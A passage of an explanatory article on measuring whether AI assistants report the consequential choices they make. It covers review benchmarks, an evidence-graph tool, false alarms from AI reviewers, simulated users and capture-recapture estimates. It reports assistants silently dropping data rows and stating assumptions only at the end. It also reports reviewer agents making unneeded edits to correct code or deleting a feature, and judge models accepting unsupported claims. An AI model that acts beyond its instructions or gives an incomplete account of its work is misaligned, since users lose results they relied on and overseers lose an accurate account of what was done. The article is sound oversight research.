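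Scores run from 0 to 1. In SpecGAP, a reviewer that makes *n* findings about a document with *m* deleted rules scores 2*w*/(*n* + *m*), where *w* is the number of correct matches, with half credit for partial ones. A reviewer that makes six findings and correctly identifies three of five deleted rules would score 6/11, or about 0.55. In SilentSwap, one score measures how closely the reviewer locates the changed lines. Another measures whether it explains the changes correctly, with full marks for explaining all five changes, half for four and nothing for fewer. In FeedbackTrace, a reviewer gets full marks for describing the right decision and half for describing part of it.

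The table shows the strongest and weakest of eight models on each score. The evidence graph organizes the record for the reviewer.

| Task | Strongest model | Its score | With evidence graph | Weakest model | Its score | With evidence graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: find missing rules | Kimi K3 | 0.49 | 0.56 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| SilentSwap: locate changes | GLM-5.3 | 0.56 | 0.71 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.26 | 0.49 |
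| SilentSwap: explain changes | Kimi K3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| FeedbackTrace: find the decision | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.51 | 0.51 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.26 | 0.28 |

These scores probably understate what current models can do, because all eight models ran with reasoning off or set to low. A reviewer also loses points on SpecGAP for finding a real gap that was already in the original document. On the other hand, the reviewers knew there were exactly five changes to find in each SilentSwap program and one decision in each FeedbackTrace session, whereas someone reviewing ordinary work doesn't know how many there are.

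FeedbackTrace can include only decisions that a user noticed. SilentSwap is therefore the better guide to unnoticed behavior, although its changes are artificial.

### How the evidence graph works

The evidence for a single choice may be spread across a long record. Sun and colleagues use an ordinary program, with no language model, to bring it together:

1. The program splits the record into small pieces, such as a line of code, a paragraph of the agent's reply, or a command with its result. Each piece keeps a link to its source.
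2. It groups the pieces into behaviors. In code, a behavior consists of a condition, an operation and a result. In a session, it consists of a request, the agent's actions and its response.
3. It groups related behaviors, such as those in one function or one task, and links groups when one uses or refers to another.
4. It shows the reviewer the relevant parts of the graph beside the original text. For code, it ranks files by how well they match the requirements, and the reviewer chooses which to read.

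In the survey script, one behavior might have the condition "any blank field", the operation "remove the row" and the result "900 rows remain". A link would show that the script calculates the means from those 900 rows.

The graph helped all eight models locate changed code and improved most other scores. Without it, three of the models cited the right evidence in an average of 67% of FeedbackTrace sessions with the shortest records, but only 42% of those with the longest. The graph raised the average for the longest records by about 11 points.

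Even with better organization, the reviewer still missed choices that the user would care about. When the researchers traced these three models' remaining failures, they found that the reviewer already had the relevant evidence in view in 69% to 81% of failures on the code tasks and in all failures on FeedbackTrace. For example, a reviewer can see the line that removes incomplete rows and still not recognize that the user would care about that choice.

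Sun and colleagues also added the graph and a set of review questions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent had to choose the best settings for a classifier but hadn't been told whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. Without the review, it raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 but let recall fall from 1.00 to 0.33, and it mentioned its assumption only at the end. With the review, it asked which measure mattered more before choosing. Each task was run only once with the review and once without, so the results are examples and don't show how often the review helps.

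### A procedure for reviewing finished work

A reviewer can look for unreported choices by starting from what changed:

1. **Compare before and after.** Use a program to list every difference between the original material and the result. If possible, do this before reading the assistant's report, which may make its own account seem complete.
2. **Group the differences into decisions.** A hundred deleted rows may come from one decision. Look for what they have in common.
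3. **Match each decision to an instruction.** Quote the words that settle it, then ask whether the opposite choice would also have satisfied them. If so, the instruction does not settle the choice.
4. **Flag the rest by consequence.** Undo each remaining decision, recalculate the result and put the largest effects first. Goel and colleagues measured unneeded edits in a similar way.
5. **Compare the flagged decisions with the decision report.** Add any that it leaves out.

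In the survey example, suppose the assistant also corrected 37 misspelled region names. The review might produce this table.

| Difference | Decision | Does an instruction settle it? | Effect of undoing it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Northern rows are gone, all without an age | Drop incomplete responses | No; keeping them would also count as cleaning | The North's mean falls from 8.0 to 7.0, and the South leads | Tell the user first |
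| 37 region names changed | Correct the spelling | Yes, "clean the data" | Not needed | Leave in the log |
| Means have one decimal place | Round the results | No | The order stays the same | Leave in the log |

This method is better at finding what the assistant did than what it failed to do. If the assistant never checked for test entries, comparing the files would not reveal the omission. The reviewer should therefore also list the rules that the result follows, as in SpecGAP, and check which of them the user requested. The list would include "Every remaining row is a real customer," which nothing in the request or the record would support.

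### False alarms

To measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 FeedbackTrace sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not.

| Reviewer | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Real cases flagged, with graph | False alarms, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

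Luna caught the most real cases only because it flagged nearly everything. False alarms would be an even bigger problem where fewer sessions contain a decision worth raising. If 10 of every 100 sessions contained one, GLM-5.3 with the graph would flag about 5 of those 10 and 14 of the other 90, so roughly a quarter of its alarms would be useful. About 11% of Luna's alarms would be useful.

A reviewer that can edit the work may do more harm than one that only reports. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% of runs and deleted the new feature in the rest. When an external checker first looked for violations and found none, the agents made no edits in any run. A reviewer should therefore be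 allowed to report that it found nothing, and should leave any changes to the user or the original assistant.

### Blind spots that the assistant and reviewer share

A second model may overlook the same choices as the first. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether session records supported agents' claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the human reader accepted 36%. The researchers used a Claude model for their analysis, and most of the sessions came from Claude Code, so a shared blind spot could explain the gap. But the model was small and may have been a poor judge, and the researchers did not test a model from another company.

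Choosing a reviewer from a different company may help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Zhu and colleagues found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had the same default for each of six coding choices. If both the assistant and the reviewer treat dropping incomplete rows as ordinary cleaning, neither will mention it.

The user can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer the original request and files and asking specific questions, such as "Which customers are in the first file but not the second?" A colleague who knows the survey may also notice things that both models miss. The automatic row count suggested earlier would catch the deletion even if both models treated it as normal.

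## Testing an assistant and estimating what was missed

Someone comparing two assistants needs to know what share of the important choices each one brings to the user's attention. Nobody has a complete list of those choices, so testers have to work from a partial one. They can build it in three ways:

- **Hide requirements.** The tester removes some requirements from a complete request and counts how many the assistant asks about or reports. One part of AgentMonBench hides rules from reviewers in a similar way.
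- **Use later complaints.** The tester finds recorded sessions in which a user objected to something, then checks whether an assistant would have raised that choice before the objection.
- **Simulate users.** A language model plays a user with hidden preferences and reveals them only under set conditions, as in *ACCORD*.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden requirements | Which of the removed requirements each assistant raises on identical tasks | Whether real requests have the same gaps |
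| Later complaints | Whether an assistant raises choices that mattered to a real user | How it handles choices that users never noticed |
| Simulated users | How a whole conversation unfolds, including how many questions the assistant asks | How a real person would reply, or what new preferences they would form |

All three designs score only choices that somebody eventually identified. If the testers and the recorded users all overlooked missing ages, an assistant could remove the 100 customers from the survey data and still get a perfect score.

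Hidden requirements may also be too easy to find. Software testers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they began adding artificial defects to programs to estimate how many real ones remained. Suppose a tester adds 10 artificial gaps to a request, and a reviewer finds 8 of them along with 12 real ones. If the reviewer also found 80% of the real gaps, there are 15 real gaps in total. But if real gaps are harder to spot and the reviewer found only 40% of them, there are 30. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites earlier researchers who argued that artificial defects are much easier to find.

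### How closely simulated users resemble people

Two studies compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes orders or bookings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, so identical assistants could score about 9 points apart if tested with different simulators.

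The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 shopping tasks. They had sorted the tasks by difficulty by running each one five times with a simulated customer. On tasks that the agent had failed all five times, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks it had completed in three of five runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Some of the gap between the results with simulated and human customers may be chance, because an agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts will fail five in a row about a third of the time.

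The simulated customer also matched some people better than others. Averaged across difficulty levels, the agent's success rate with simulated customers differed by 11.7 points from its rate with speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 points from its rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models used as simulators inflated the agent's performance, partly because they volunteered details, such as order numbers, that people often left out. Tests with simulated users can therefore understate how often an assistant needs to ask questions. The simulators also used less accusatory language than people, so they may be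 a poor guide to which choices people would complain about.

Telling a simulator to be more realistic may not make it so. When Zhou and colleagues told one to behave more like the people in their study, its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. In both studies, though, participants acted out goals the researchers had given them, so the results do not show how people behave when they form their own preferences during a task.

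### Replaying real sessions

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds each simulated user from a recording of a real person working with a coding agent. A language model lists what the person wanted, how they judged the work and what led them to make each request. The simulated user then works with a new agent on the same task and makes a request only when the conditions for it arise.

In one recording, a developer wanted a command to print its help text when someone used it incorrectly. A review of the change suggested adding a hint to explain why the text had appeared, and only then did the developer ask for one. In two replays, the simulated developer's request depended on the review, as it should for a triggered preference. The simulated developer asked for the hint when the new agent's review made a similar suggestion, and never brought it up when the review did not.

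The researchers tested the method on 89 recorded sessions. A judge model rated the simulated replies 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, compared with 51.3 for the best alternative. They also replayed each session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. With a good simulated user, the second agent should score higher. With the new method, it did so in 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. With the three other simulators, the figure was between 51% and 56%, not reliably better than chance. However, in about half of the replays, the new simulated users asked for work that the real person had never requested.

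Sixteen people then provided sessions of their own and read replays in which a simulated version of them worked with three agents. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Fourteen of the 16 changed their rankings of the agents. The study did not follow up to see whether the new rankings served them better.

Kim and colleagues ranked five models on 58 tasks and found that the best model depended on the kind of task. Some tasks included requests that the user would make only if a particular situation arose.

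| Model | Rank on 35 tasks without such requests | Rank on 23 tasks with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 5 |

Each model did each task only once, so the models' exact ranking is uncertain. But when a test includes every requirement at the start, the assistant that scores best could be the wrong one for someone whose preferences emerge during the work.

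Replays have two weaknesses as a test of whether an assistant surfaces its choices. First, the simulated user assumes the real user accepted anything they did not object to, and ignores any new behavior the recording gives no evidence about. If the survey user never noticed the deleted rows, their simulated version won't either.

Second, the scoring can penalize useful questions. It multiplies the share of goals the agent met by (*n* + 1)/(*m* + 1), where *n* is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request and *m* is the number the simulated user sent. If the real user sent three messages and the simulated user sent four, an agent that met every goal would score 4/5, even if the extra message answered an important question. A tester interested in discretionary choices should count useful questions separately.

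### Estimating how many choices reviewers missed

Testers can also use the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many choices nobody found. Biologists estimate animal populations with a similar method, called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then see how many in a second catch have marks. Researchers introduced the method to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Each reviewer's list of findings takes the place of one catch.

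Suppose two reviewers separately examine the same job. One finds 12 unreported choices and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If the second reviewer also found half of all the unreported choices, the total is 20. In general, the estimate is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and *m* is the number they both found. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different choices, so both missed about 4.

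With lists this short, the estimate depends heavily on the overlap.

| Choices on both lists | Different choices found | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |

Reviewers may describe the same choice in different words, so someone has to match the lists carefully. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction for small samples gives (13 × 11)/7 − 1, or about 19.4, in the original example. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (1999), El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections and found that Chapman's version was the best of six for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

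The estimates are less reliable as counts. Briand and colleagues tested several estimation methods on eight documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The methods tended to underestimate the total, and the researchers found none accurate enough to recommend with fewer than four inspectors. An estimate from two reviewers is therefore a better reason to continue reviewing than to stop.

### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

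The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every choice is equally easy to find. Suppose the survey job contains 30 unreported choices, but both reviewers consider 10 of them, including the deletion of incomplete rows, too routine to mention. Of the other 20, one reviewer could still find 12 and the other 10, with 6 in common. The estimate would still be 20, implying that they had missed 4 choices when they had missed 14, and they couldn't detect the error from their lists.

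Choices that are hard to find can cause this problem even if reviewers sometimes notice them. Suppose two reviewers each have a 90% chance of finding any one of 10 easy choices and a 10% chance of finding any one of 20 hard ones. On average, each would find 9 easy choices and 2 hard ones, and they would have about 8.3 in common. The estimated total would be 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15, which is half the true number. Because the reviewers mostly find the same easy choices, their lists look nearly complete.

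The estimate will instead be too high if one reviewer concentrates on the data and the other on the presentation, because their lists will overlap less.

AI reviewers may be especially likely to miss the same choices. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This evidence is indirect, because giving a wrong answer is different from overlooking a choice.

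An estimate based on the overlap between two records can fail badly when both miss the same things. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), two logs of agents' actions lost entries during the same outages. The 95% interval calculated from their overlap included the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. Similarly, running one AI reviewer twice would probably produce two lists with a large overlap and a misleadingly low estimate of the total.

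### The chance that the next choice is of a new kind

Capture-recapture estimates how many problems reviewers missed in one job. Someone who has reviewed many jobs may instead want to know how likely the next problem is to be of a new kind. By the Good-Turing estimate, this chance is about *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of problems seen so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

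Suppose a team has recorded 40 choices that its users objected to.

| Kind of choice | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Dropping incomplete responses | 14 |
| Merging answer categories | 10 |
| Correcting names wrongly | 7 |
| Overwriting a file | 5 |
| Four other kinds | 1 each |

Four kinds appeared once, so the chance that the next objection concerns a new kind is about 4/40, or 10%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 40 observations at random. Its kind would be new to someone who had seen only the other 39 if it appeared just once on the list, which is true of 4 of the 40.

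If the team receives five objections next month, the chance that at least one is of a new kind is about 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The team should therefore expect to keep finding gaps in its rules, even though it has already seen most kinds of objection.

The result depends on how finely the team sorts its observations. If it counted dropping responses with no age separately from dropping those with no postcode, it might have more kinds that appeared only once. The estimate also assumes that future jobs resemble past ones, so the team should start a new count after changing models. The list contains only objections, so the estimate predicts new kinds of objection but not new kinds of behavior that go unnoticed.

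### Forecasting rare behavior

Some behavior is so rare that a test will probably miss it. If an assistant overwrites an original file in 1 job out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 jobs has only about a 10% chance of catching it. A company that runs 100,000 jobs should expect about ten cases.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from smaller tests. They measure the chance that each prompt will produce the behavior, which may be tiny, rather than only recording whether it did so once. They then look at how the risk from the worst prompts grows with the number of prompts. If *p* is the chance for the riskiest 1 in *n* prompts, they find that −ln(−ln *p*) rises roughly linearly with ln *n*. They fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it to estimate the risk for larger numbers of prompts.

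In practice, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75.

| Riskiest prompt out of | −ln *p* | Chance of the behavior | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.10% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.05% | Forecast |

The researchers tested this on Claude models that are now out of date. In one set of tests, on instructions for making dangerous substances, they used 900 prompts to forecast the greatest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all settings for this test, the method underestimated the risk in about a third of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

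A forecast within a factor of ten can separate a negligible risk from a serious one, but it is too rough to compare similar risks. It also depends on later prompts resembling those in the test. Most importantly, the tester has to name the behavior first. For example, they could forecast how often an assistant will delete rows without saying so only if they already knew to look for deleted rows.

### A checklist of measures

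A tester should record four things for each assistant, using the same jobs:

1. **Share of consequential choices surfaced.** Combine everything that the assistant, reviewers, tests and users identified, and keep the choices that would change a conclusion or be hard to reverse. Count how many the assistant raised while the user could still change them. If it raised 8 of 16, the share is 50%. If about 4 more remain undiscovered, the share is closer to 40%, and blind spots could make it lower still.
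2. **False alarms.** Ask users whether each item was worth raising, not whether they changed it. Someone may be glad to see a choice and still agree with the assistant.
3. **User time.** Add up the minutes spent answering questions, reading reports and correcting work. Without the last of these, an assistant that never asks anything would look efficient.
4. **Objections raised only after delivery.** Count the jobs in which a user objected to a choice after receiving the finished work. Then pick some jobs at random, including ones with no complaints, and show users every choice that a close review can find. If users objected to 3 of 100 jobs on their own but object to 4 of 20 after a close review, they are missing most of the problems. Even if they object to none of the 20, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.
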